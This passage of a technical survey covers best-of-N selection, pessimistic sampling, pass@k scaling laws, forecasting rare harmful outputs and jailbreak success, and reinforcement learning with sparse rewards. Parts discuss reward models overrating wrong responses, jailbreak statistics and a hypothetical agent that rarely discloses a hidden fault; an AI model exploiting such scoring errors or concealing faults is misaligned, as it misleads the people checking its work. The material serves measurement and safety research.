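The best N grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), which is 10,000 here. The loss at that N is of order (Cε²)^(1/3), or 0.1, about three times the lower bound of 0.03 for all algorithms. A better proof wouldn't close the gap, because for every N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with a small C on which best-of-N loses about ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for all algorithms is of order ε.

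Best-of-N does better if the uniform coverage coefficient C_∞, the largest density ratio, is moderate. The loss from drawing too few samples then falls exponentially, as exp(−N/C_∞), so N can stay closer to C_∞. If C_∞ is 1,000 and ε² is 10^-6, about 6,900 draws give a loss of order 0.08. In general, the loss is within a logarithmic factor of √(C_∞ε²).

This better result covers the case where each response is either good or bad, because C and C_∞ are then both 1/p. With the right N, best-of-N is nearly as good as any algorithm in the framework. But the right N depends on p, which differs from prompt to prompt and takes a lot of compute to estimate.

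Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that expected reward is often the wrong measure. Most reward models learn from comparisons between responses, so the size of a score means little. They instead use the win rate, which is the chance that the chosen response beats a new sample from the base model, with ties counting as half. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks two base-model responses. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, though it still gets worse when N is too large.

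The win rate, however, is a poor guide to rare good responses. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N beats a fresh draw from the base model at most N/(N + 1) of the time, since the fresh draw has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being the best of all N + 1. With no ties and a perfect scorer, best-of-100 wins 99% of the time. Returning a one-in-a-million response instead can add at most one percentage point, however much better that response is. When responses are only good or bad, ties are common and the win rate gives the same information as expected reward.

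### Limiting trust in high scores

Best-of-N uses N both to search and to limit how far it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate these jobs in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism. It has a second setting, β, and larger values of β mean less trust. The algorithm aims for the distribution with the highest expected score after subtracting β times the chi-squared divergence from the base model. That distribution multiplies each response's base probability by a weight:

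w(y) = max(0, (score of y − λ)/β)

The normalising constant λ makes the new probabilities add up to one. Responses that score below λ get weight zero. Above λ, the weight grows linearly with the score. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed 1 + 1/β.

The algorithm first draws N responses, sorts them by score and finds the λ for which their weights average one. It then computes the largest weight any response could have, (1 − λ)/β. Finally, it goes through N new draws, accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by that largest weight, and returns the first response it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more draw from the base model.

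Suppose that 80% of the base model's responses score 0.2, almost all the rest score 0.6, and one in a million scores 1 by mistake. With β at 0.04, λ is 0.4. Responses that score 0.2 get weight 0, those that score 0.6 get 5, and the mistaken one gets 15. The algorithm accepts the mistaken response whenever it comes up, but it also accepts a third of the responses that score 0.6, which come up far more often. It therefore returns the mistaken response about 1.5 times in 100,000, however large N is. Best-of-N with 3 million draws returns it 95% of the time.

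With β set to √(ε²/C), Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most of order √(Cε²), which matches the limit for all algorithms up to a constant factor. This guarantee requires on the order of √(C/ε²) draws, again ignoring logarithms. For C = 1,000 and ε² = 10^-6, that is about 32,000 draws, compared with 10,000 for best-of-N at its best N. Drawing more doesn't weaken the guarantee, a property they call scaling monotonicity.

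If the algorithm penalised KL divergence instead of chi-squared divergence, weights would grow exponentially with the score, and rejection sampling could need about e^(1/β) draws. For β = 0.04, that is about 7 × 10^10 draws, compared with a modest multiple of 25 under the chi-squared penalty.

InferenceTimePessimism can't supply information that the reward model lacks, so it treats a mistaken high score the same as a deserved one. If the one-in-a-million response in the example is the only good one, the algorithm returns it only 1.5 times in 100,000, and best-of-N with 3 million draws works better. Like best-of-N's guarantee, the algorithm's guarantee is empty when Cε² reaches 1. The best β depends on C and ε², which developers seldom know.

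Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using 8,192 draws per problem. They reported results at the best β for InferenceTimePessimism but kept N fixed for best-of-N, which favours the new method. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, for a weak reward model (OASST) and a stronger one (ARMO-RM).

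| Base model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, InferenceTimePessimism | ARMO-RM, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N did worse than the base model in all four cases, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented this drop. With the stronger reward model, best-of-N did better each time, mostly by small margins. Huang and colleagues plotted ARMO-RM's scores for one problem and found that the best correct answers scored higher than any wrong one. On a problem like that, drawing more samples does no harm, and caution can only reduce accuracy.

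Sriraman and Block propose a simpler way to limit reliance on the reward. Their variant of best-of-N draws N responses and returns a random one from the top N/M by score, for a fixed M. No response becomes more than about M times as likely as under the base model, however large N is, and they prove that the win-rate guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it penalises all unusual responses, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. A large prediction error suggests that a response is unlike those the reward model can judge reliably, so their method subtracts a multiple of this error from the score.

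On GSM8K, ordinary best-of-N peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. With the correction, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at 512 draws. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks unlike the network's training data, ordinary best-of-N fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Choosing the response with the smallest prediction error, without using the reward model, gave 22.1% accuracy at 512 draws.

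Penalizing atypical responses helps when many typical responses are good. When p, the base model's probability of a good response, is tiny, good responses may look unusual, and the penalty could remove them along with the responses the reward model overrates.

### Submitting several answers

Some tasks allow more than one attempt, as when a programmer tries five suggested fixes and keeps whichever works. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) study algorithms that draw N responses, submit up to k of them and succeed if any one is correct. They assume a single correct answer, so C is 1/p, where p is the base model's probability of that answer.

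Their method, Best-of-Majority, counts how often each answer appears among the N draws and discards every answer whose share is below a threshold. It then submits the k remaining answers with the highest reward-model scores. The threshold in their theorem is 3/(4C), or three quarters of the correct answer's base probability. With N somewhat larger than C, the shortfall is at most of order

ε_opt + √(C × ε²/k)

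where ε_opt is the reward model's error on the correct answer itself. Di and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms.

Extra submissions help because the reward model has to overrate several answers to cause a failure. Each answer that passes the threshold is fairly common, so each large mistake adds noticeably to ε². If k wrong answers displace the correct one, the total error is divided among them, and the smallest of their errors shrinks as 1/√k. For C = 1,000 and ε² = 10^-6, ten submissions reduce that part of the bound from about 0.03 to 0.01. Extra submissions do not reduce ε_opt. If the reward model badly underrates the correct answer, that answer may never be submitted, however many submissions are allowed.

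Majority voting submits the k most common answers, so it can fail even with unlimited draws if k wrong answers are each more common than the correct one. Best-of-N selects answers by their reward model scores, but it can pick rare answers that the reward model overrates, so its worst-case loss grows with N.

Di and colleagues drew 500 responses per problem from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems. With one submission per problem, best-of-N solved 83.6% of the problems, majority voting solved 86.4%, and Best-of-Majority solved up to 87.4%, depending on the threshold. With ten submissions, all three methods scored within half a percentage point of 90%.

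The threshold removes rare mistakes, but it also removes rare correct answers. With a threshold of 0.5% and 500 draws, an answer must appear at least three times to be kept. A correct answer with a base probability of one in 10,000 is unlikely to appear even once, and if it does, it will almost always be discarded. Best-of-Majority therefore improves the choice among answers the base model already gives fairly often, but it does not help find rare ones.

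### When the checker is exact

With an exact checker, ε² is zero, so trusting the scores does no harm and there is no reason to be cautious. Best-of-N then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, the highest that any selection rule can achieve with N samples.

When the reward model equals the true reward, coverage is the only limit. Sriraman and Block prove that even in this case, with no density ratio above M, an algorithm may need about M draws, up to logarithmic factors, to come close to the target policy's win rate.

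A checker counts as exact only if its rate of false passes is small compared with p. Suppose p is one in a million and the checker wrongly passes one bad response in 10,000. About 100 bad responses then pass for every good one, so a search that stops at the first pass returns a good response only about 1% of the time. Automatic checkers in benchmarks make mistakes, and a given rate of false passes does the most damage on the problems where p is smallest.

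## What pass@k curves reveal about rare successes

With an exact checker, best-of-N's success rate is pass@N, so measured pass@k curves are the most direct evidence of how rare good responses are. Most published curves are averages over a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, and the average behaves very differently from the curve for any single problem.

### What n draws can establish

If c of n responses are correct, the standard estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment. That is because k responses picked at random from n independent draws are equivalent to k independent draws, which all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, where p is the model's probability of a correct response. Putting the observed rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives values that are too low on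 average. With one success in ten draws, it gives a pass@10 of 65%, while the unbiased estimate is 100%. When k equals n, the unbiased estimate for one problem can only be 0 or 100%, so it is informative only when averaged over many problems.

The pass@k estimator is undefined when k is larger than n, the number of draws, and it gives zero for every k when c, the number of successes, is zero. But n failures only put an upper limit on p, the probability that a single draw succeeds. At 95% confidence the limit is about 3/n, because n draws at p = 3/n would all fail about 5% of the time. Getting below that limit with the same number of draws requires sampling from a different distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this to estimate probabilities near 10^-4 from 500 draws.

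Even a large number of draws often produces no correct response. Brown and colleagues released results from 10,000 Llama-3-70B-Instruct draws per problem on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. On 87 of the 140 problems, no response passed the tests. Each of those problems could have a per-draw success probability p of 3 × 10^-4, which would make its pass@1,000 about 26%, or a p so small that no practical number of draws would be enough.

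A measured success rate of zero can also come from a faulty checker. Among 128 school mathematics problems, the only one that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved in 10,000 attempts had a wrong answer in the answer key. Brown and colleagues also ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and for 35 of 122 problems, some of these solutions failed.

### Why averages follow a power law

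Brown and colleagues found that pass@k keeps rising over a very wide range of k. On SWE-bench Lite, where a model has to fix real bugs in software projects, the share of bugs fixed by at least one attempt rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% with one draw to 57% with 10,000 on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. Many of the curves roughly follow the formula

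pass@k ≈ exp(−A × k^(−b))

with positive constants A and b that depend on the model and the benchmark. The quantity A × k^(−b) is −ln(pass@k), which is close to the share of unsolved problems once that share is small. The unsolved share therefore falls as a power of k. Some curves strayed from the formula, most clearly on formal proofs.

A power law is puzzling here because the chance that k draws all fail on a single problem, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially with k. If p is 0.01, then 100 draws all fail 37% of the time, and 1,000 all fail only 0.004% of the time. Under a power law, going from 100 draws to 1,000 cuts the share of unsolved problems by the same modest factor as going from 10 to 100.

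Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that both patterns occur in the same data. They used the draws from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and records of jailbreaks on 159 harmful requests. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to give a response its developers trained it to refuse. For each problem and each request, the probability that all k attempts fail fell exponentially with k. The average of this probability followed a power law over the MATH problems, and also over the harmful requests for all but one of the jailbroken models.

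The explanation is that p varies across problems. Let f(p) be the density of p over the benchmark. The average failure rate after k draws is

average failure = ∫ (1 − p)^k × f(p) dp, over p from 0 to 1

When k is large, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is within a few multiples of 1/k. So only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that f(p) is close to C × p^(a−1) there, for some positive constants C and a. Substituting u = kp gives

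average failure ≈ ∫ e^(−kp) × C × p^(a−1) dp = C × k^(−a) × ∫ u^(a−1) × e^(−u) du

The last integral is the gamma function of a, which doesn't depend on k, so the average failure rate falls as k^(−a). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, the converse: if the average follows a power law with exponent a, the density of p near zero must behave like p^(a−1).

With a = 0.3, drawing ten times as many samples cuts the unsolved share almost exactly in half (10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.50). Cutting it to a tenth takes about 2,200 times as many samples. The table compares two imaginary benchmarks with the same pass@1 of 23%. Every problem in the first has p = 0.23, while p in the second varies across problems with density 0.3 × p^(−0.7).

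| Draws k | Unsolved, every problem at p = 0.23 | Unsolved, density 0.3 × p^(−0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 77% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 44% |
| 100 | less than 10^-11 | 22% |
| 1,000 | less than 10^-100 | 11% |
| 10,000 | less than 10^-100 | 5.7% |

In the second benchmark, 6.3% of the problems have p below 1 in 10,000, which is close to the 5.7% that remain unsolved after 10,000 draws. In general, the problems still unsolved after k draws are roughly those with p below 1/k, so the height of a pass@k curve at k is roughly the share of problems with p above 1/k. The exponent a describes how quickly the share of problems with p below a threshold shrinks as the threshold approaches 0. Adding or removing hard problems would change it.

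Llama 3 8B, the one exception in the jailbreak data, fits this account. Its share of requests that resisted every attempt fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request had succeeded within the sampling budget, so no group of requests with p near zero slowed the decline. Any finite benchmark must eventually behave this way if all its problems have p above zero, because the hardest problem comes to account for nearly all the remaining failures, and its failure rate falls exponentially.

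It is less clear how training changes the curve. Brown and colleagues found that curves for models from the same family have similar slopes, but better models reach the same pass rate with fewer draws. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead finds that the power law in k becomes steeper with more training compute on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. If that holds more widely, larger training runs raise p in general and also leave fewer problems with tiny p, so each tenfold increase in draws solves a larger share of the remaining problems.

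### Predicting pass@k at large k

Drawing 10,000 responses per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict pass@k from far fewer. They usually plot measured pass@k against k on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often fails. The points all come from the same draws, so they aren't independent, and some are noisier than others. A fast-falling part of the curve may also hide a slow-falling one. If the unsolved share is 0.8/k + 0.05/k^0.2, a line through its values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.025% of problems remain unsolved at k = 10,000, but the true figure is 0.8%, about thirty times higher.

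Kazdan and colleagues model the spread of p directly, by assuming that it follows a beta distribution, a two-parameter family of distributions between 0 and 1, and choosing the parameters that make the observed success counts most probable. They also give each new draw to the problem with the fewest successes so far, since easy problems hardly affect pass@k at large k. Across their models and datasets, this combination gave the predictions closest to the values measured with 10,000 draws per problem, whereas the straight-line method often predicted success rates above 100%. They could not test predictions that depend on p below about 10^-4, because 10,000 draws per problem are too few to measure such low probabilities.

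The same assumption has worked for predicting jailbreaks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

These forecasts depend on the assumed distribution more than their accuracy suggests. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n draws per problem do not in general determine average pass@k for k above n, however many problems the benchmark has. If p is the probability of success on a problem, the success counts can be used to estimate the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. But pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which expands into powers of p up to p^k, and the counts don't directly measure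 the averages of the powers above n. Adding problems only makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise.

Singh and Singh examined how much this matters using the data with 10,000 draws per problem. They asked what someone could have concluded from only 16 or 64 draws per problem, given an unlimited number of similar problems. The table shows the share of problems unsolved after 1,000 draws.

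| Model and benchmark | Measured with 10,000 draws | Range compatible with 16 draws | Range compatible with 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 17% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 71% | 50% to 78% | 71% |

With 64 draws the ranges are narrow, but only because they assume an unlimited number of problems, which removes all the noise in the counts. Real benchmarks have a few hundred problems, so their ranges would be wider.

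The beta distribution did reasonably well on three of the four rows, overstating the unsolved share by 6% to 43% of its value. On GSM8K it predicted an unsolved share of 0.001%, about 200 times too low. All but one of the 127 GSM8K problems had p above 0.2, and the other had 13 successes in 10,000 draws. A smooth curve fitted to the easy problems doesn't capture one isolated hard problem. A model that behaves well on almost every prompt but almost never on a few would produce data of the same shape, and this kind of forecast would miss those few prompts, which are the ones that matter.

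### Forecasting across prompts

Developers often care about rare behaviour across many prompts. A model may receive billions of requests, far more than tests before release can cover, and a harmful response to any one of them could do damage. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), even OpenAI's simulation of realistic use cannot measure a behaviour precisely once it is rare enough.

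In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows a given behaviour. This is p, but for an unwanted behaviour instead of a good response. From measurements on m prompts, they predict the largest elicitation probability among a much larger set of n prompts.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a threshold falls linearly as the threshold rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the score that only one prompt in n should exceed. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a standard distribution for maxima.

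The method assumes that −ln p for the most dangerous prompt shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has p = 10^-6 and the most dangerous of 1,000 has p = 10^-4. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, or p of about 0.2%, and 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, or about 1.7%.

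In their main tests, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts requesting harmful information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence directly from the model's token probabilities, so they could measure extremely small values without sampling. When they used the Gumbel-tail method to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 90,000 prompts from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other forecasts must often have missed by a lot. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

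A model can word the same information in many ways, and one fixed sentence captures only one of them. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or more responses to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the largest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts are sensitive to which prompts are in the test set, because the line is fitted to only ten of them. If the test set misses the most dangerous kind of prompt, the line has the wrong slope, and the error grows as the line is extrapolated further. Averaging the forecasts from many random test sets halved the error in a related task, forecasting how many prompts exceed a given probability. Jones and colleagues also drew test and deployment prompts from the same distribution, although real attackers change their prompts in response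 to what works.

A bad response can be likely across many prompts even if it is unlikely on each one. If 100,000 prompts each have a 10^-5 probability of eliciting a bad response, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. The same arithmetic applies to good responses, but it helps less, because someone who needs a good response to a particular prompt doesn't benefit from a good response to a different one.

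### What inflates pass@k

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if the checker accepts any of k responses, so at large k even an unlikely lucky guess can be enough. On multiple-choice questions with four options, random guessing has p = 0.25 and reaches a pass@16 of 99%. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves such questions out of its pass@k comparisons for this reason. Open-ended questions reduce the problem only if they have many plausible answers. The AIME, a mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would solve 63% of its problems within 1,000 draws, and a model that can rule out some answers would need fewer draws to reach that rate.

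In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such guesses in real responses. They cut a response off at many points, had the model continue it 128 times from each point, and recorded how often the model reached the right answer. This frequency estimates the prefix value, the chance that a partly written response will reach the right answer. In a sound solution, the prefix value should rise as the model makes progress. If it stays near zero and jumps only at the very end, the model probably guessed.

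On AIME problems from 2024, 20% of the correct responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, had such a late jump, compared with 14% for the 7-billion-parameter version and none for Qwen3-32B, a larger model trained to reason at length. Discounting the suspect responses on the 2025 problems lowered pass@k considerably for both Qwen2.5 models. Guessing mattered less on the school mathematics problems that Brown and colleagues examined. They found valid reasoning in over 90% of the 105 correct responses they read from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

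One remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@k, which counts a response only if both are correct. Another language model judges the chain of thought (the reasoning written before the answer).

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested those judges on 720 correct solutions by replacing one number in the middle of the reasoning with a wrong one and leaving the final answer alone. The three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. For two of the judges, acceptance fell sharply only when the final answer was wrong, and ordinary pass@k already excludes those solutions. The third accepted most wrong answers too. On recent models, CoT-Pass@k was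 on average only 4.1 percentage points below pass@k, compared with 19.7 points on older models, but a small gap is poor evidence of sound reasoning when the judges miss errors like these.

Tests are an imperfect check on sampled programs because incorrect programs can pass them. On any one problem, extra draws don't change the share of passing programs that are correct, so false passes limit accuracy. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this limit by running programs that had passed two benchmarks' standard tests on much more thorough hidden tests. Weaker models had a larger share of passing programs that were wrong. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single response from GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited draws.

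False passes do the most harm at large k. The model solves easy problems within a few draws, so the problems left after many draws are hard, and a program that passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as 1 and a wrong program that passed as −4. With those scores, the best limit was five draws or fewer for all four models they examined, even with no penalty for extra draws. When the penalty for a false pass was large enough, the best choice was not to try at all.

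The same mistakes can distort the curve itself. If p is 10^-6 and one response in 10,000 is wrong but passes, the measured pass@10,000 is 64%, while the true value is 1%. Problems that the model never solves then look like ones it solves rarely, so the benchmark seems to have fewer hopeless problems than it does. Formal proofs largely avoid this distortion because a proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof.

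### Behaviour that nobody can check

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can pick out the correct response. On MATH, Brown and colleagues found that pass@k for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 draws to 98.44% with 10,000. Accuracy with majority voting and reward models, which select a response without the answer key, rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% at best. These methods failed to select the correct responses behind almost all of the gain in pass@k.

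Without a checker, a user can only pick a response at random, and its success rate is p at every k. Suppose a coding agent discloses a hidden fault in 1% of its reports on a task. A developer who plants the fault in a test environment knows what to look for and would measure a pass@300 of 95%. In real use, nobody knows the fault is there. A user could ask for 300 reports, but a few may mention faults that don't exist, and nothing in the reports shows which disclosures are true. Some disclosures are easy to confirm, for example by rerunning the test they name. Where no such check exists, a user who picks one report still has a 1% chance of getting one that discloses the fault.

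## Why training on rewards inherits the limit

When nobody can pick the good response out of many, extra draws don't help, so the model has to produce good responses more often. Reinforcement learning is a common way to achieve this, but it learns from responses the model has produced, so a small p slows training for the same reason it slows search.

### What a group of failures contributes

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses a policy gradient, an estimate from sampled responses of the parameter change that raises the average reward fastest. In the simplest version, the outcome reward r is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, and the update follows an estimate of

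gradient = average of r(y) × ∇ ln π(y | x), over responses y drawn from the model

Here π is the model in training, and ∇ ln π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that raises the log probability of y fastest. Bad responses have r = 0 and add nothing, so the gradient equals p times the average of ∇ ln π(y | x) over good responses. A small p therefore weakens the gradient even without sampling noise.

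A model with a single parameter θ, whose probability of a good response is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), illustrates how long training can take. Following the gradient changes θ at the rate p(1 − p), and therefore p at the rate p²(1 − p)². If p starts at a small value p₀, it takes about 1/p₀ units of time to reach one half. When p₀ is 10^-4, that is about 10,000 units, and about 9,000 of them pass before p reaches 10^-3.

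GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, samples a group of responses to each prompt. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If one response out of 64 succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9 and each failure's is about −0.13. If all 64 fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. When each response succeeds with probability p = 10^-4, all 64 fail (1 − 10^-4)^64, or 99.4%, of the time.

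The table gives the chance that a group contains at least one success. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) calls groups of 8 or 16 typical.

| Base probability p | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 10^-2 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 10^-3 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 10^-4 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.64% |
| 10^-6 | 0.0008% | 0.0016% | 0.0064% |

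A prompt that comes up ten times during training, with 64 responses sampled each time, gets 640 responses in total. At p = 10^-4, the chance of at least one success among them is about 6%. If one occurs, the update depends on that single response, so it is very noisy.

Groups without a success are common in practice. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct produced no correct response in 32 attempts on more than half of the problems in DAPO-MATH-17K, a mathematics training set. Many training programs skip groups with identical rewards to save computation, which removes the hardest prompts from training. In a sparse-reward experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), about 90% of groups contained only failures at the start, but this share fell as the model learned from the other groups.

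### Rewarding the best of k

Some researchers train for pass@k directly. Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, its gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by a factor:

∇ pass@k = k × (1 − p)^(k−1) × ∇p

*Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) derives this factor as the marginal value of raising p for someone who will draw k responses. For k = 64, it is 63.6 at p = 10^-4, 1 at p = 0.064, and about 7 × 10^-18 at p = 0.5. Training effort therefore shifts from prompts that 64 draws already solve to prompts that they seldom solve.

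But the factor can't exceed k, and it multiplies a gradient that is proportional to p. In a real batch, it multiplies the contributions of the sampled successes, so if there are none, the product is zero for every k. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses a version that credits a response only if the group would have failed without it. A group then gives a signal only when exactly one of its k responses succeeds. For k = 64, this happens 37% of the time at p = 1/64 but only 0.64% of the time at p = 10^-4.

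Better estimators help a model learn more from the successes that do occur. In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) reduced gradient variance by 77.4% on a small Llama model compared with an earlier pass@k method. They also improved pass@256 by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The objective can also help when someone supplies the correct answers. Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned Mistral-7B on answers to MATH problems, weighting each problem for pass@64. Pass@64 was 67.6%, up from 59.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, while pass@1 was 13.5%, down from 15.8%. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the model had to find the answers itself, and they gave it a short round of supervised training beforehand.

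Qu and colleagues tested harder problems, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed on all 128 attempts. Long training with ordinary rewards made about 6% of them solvable. Training for pass@k did no better, and larger values of k gave worse results. Bonuses for more random token choices made the model's output increasingly random without producing more solutions. Since 128 failures only show that p is probably below 2.3%, some of these problems may have been solvable with ordinary training from the start.

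### Fewer reward queries, but not fewer samples

Training uses both samples from a model and reward queries (requests for a person or checker to score a response). Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) count the two separately in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* An expert's judgement may cost far more than a sample, so an algorithm that needs few judgements can be valuable even if it draws many samples.

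In this setting, the target policy maximises expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. It multiplies each response's base probability by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If rewards run from 0 to R_max, no response can be more than exp(R_max/β) times as likely under the target policy as under the base model, so a large β keeps the two close.

Suppose good responses have reward 1 and base probability p = 10^-6, and bad ones have reward 0. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is e^10, or about 22,000, and even the target policy gives a good response only about 2% of the time. With β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 485 million. The target policy then gives a good response 99.8% of the time, and the coverage coefficient C_∞ is about 1/p, or a million.

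A passive algorithm queries the rewards of responses its current model produces. In the worst case, it needs about min(C_∞, exp(R_max/β)) reward queries. Active exploration instead looks for informative responses. Foster and colleagues describe each response by d numerical features and assume that differences in reward are linear in those features. The number of queries needed to determine the scores of unjudged responses then grows only polynomially with d.

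An algorithm that can score responses may still need many samples to find a good one. Foster and colleagues prove that, for worst-case problems with enough features, the algorithm needs at least about the smaller of C_∞ and exp(R_max/β) samples, up to constants, including one in the exponent. The exception is an algorithm that queries the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses. In the proof, a single good response has a low probability under the base model, and reweighting the model makes this response likely only if the weights are almost exactly right. The algorithm must therefore either try a number of weightings that is exponential in d or draw about C_∞ responses from the base model.

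Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to both limits. It draws pairs of responses from the base model and queries a pair's rewards only if the difference between the two responses' features is unlike the differences in pairs already queried. The number of queried pairs is limited by d, however many samples the algorithm draws. It then fits a linear reward, uses rejection sampling to draw responses with high predicted rewards, queries their actual rewards, and refits. To avoid selecting responses because of prediction errors, it ignores predicted rewards in directions that the queried pairs don't cover.

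The number of reward queries SpannerSampling makes doesn't depend on C_∞, but the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to C_∞. The finished policy also needs about C_∞ draws from the base model for every response it returns. If C_∞ is a million, SpannerSampling saves a great deal of human judgement, but returning a one-in-a-million response still takes about a million draws.

Exploring one step at a time can take much less computation than exploring whole responses. If the target policy makes each of 50 steps at most twice as likely as the base model does, the density ratio for a whole response can be as high as 2^50, or about 10^15. Foster and colleagues give a multi-turn version of SpannerSampling whose computation grows only polynomially with the number of steps and the largest ratio for a single step, which is 2 in this example. It restarts generation from partly written responses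 and learns which continuations are worth pursuing. The guarantee requires the target policy to have a linear form at every step, which doesn't follow from linear rewards for whole responses. This assumption in effect lets the algorithm learn a step-by-step score from outcome rewards.

### The likelihood quantile

SpannerSampling still requires a search when the model is used. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, instead study how many reward queries it takes to train the improvement into the model. They train only the last layer of a network and assume that each prompt has one correct response, H tokens long. They also assume that some setting of the last layer scores each correct next token above every alternative by at least a margin γ.

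Let α be the base model's probability of the correct response, which is p in this setting. For prompts where it is at least α, a variant of policy gradient reaches an average success rate of 1 − ε after about

(1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries

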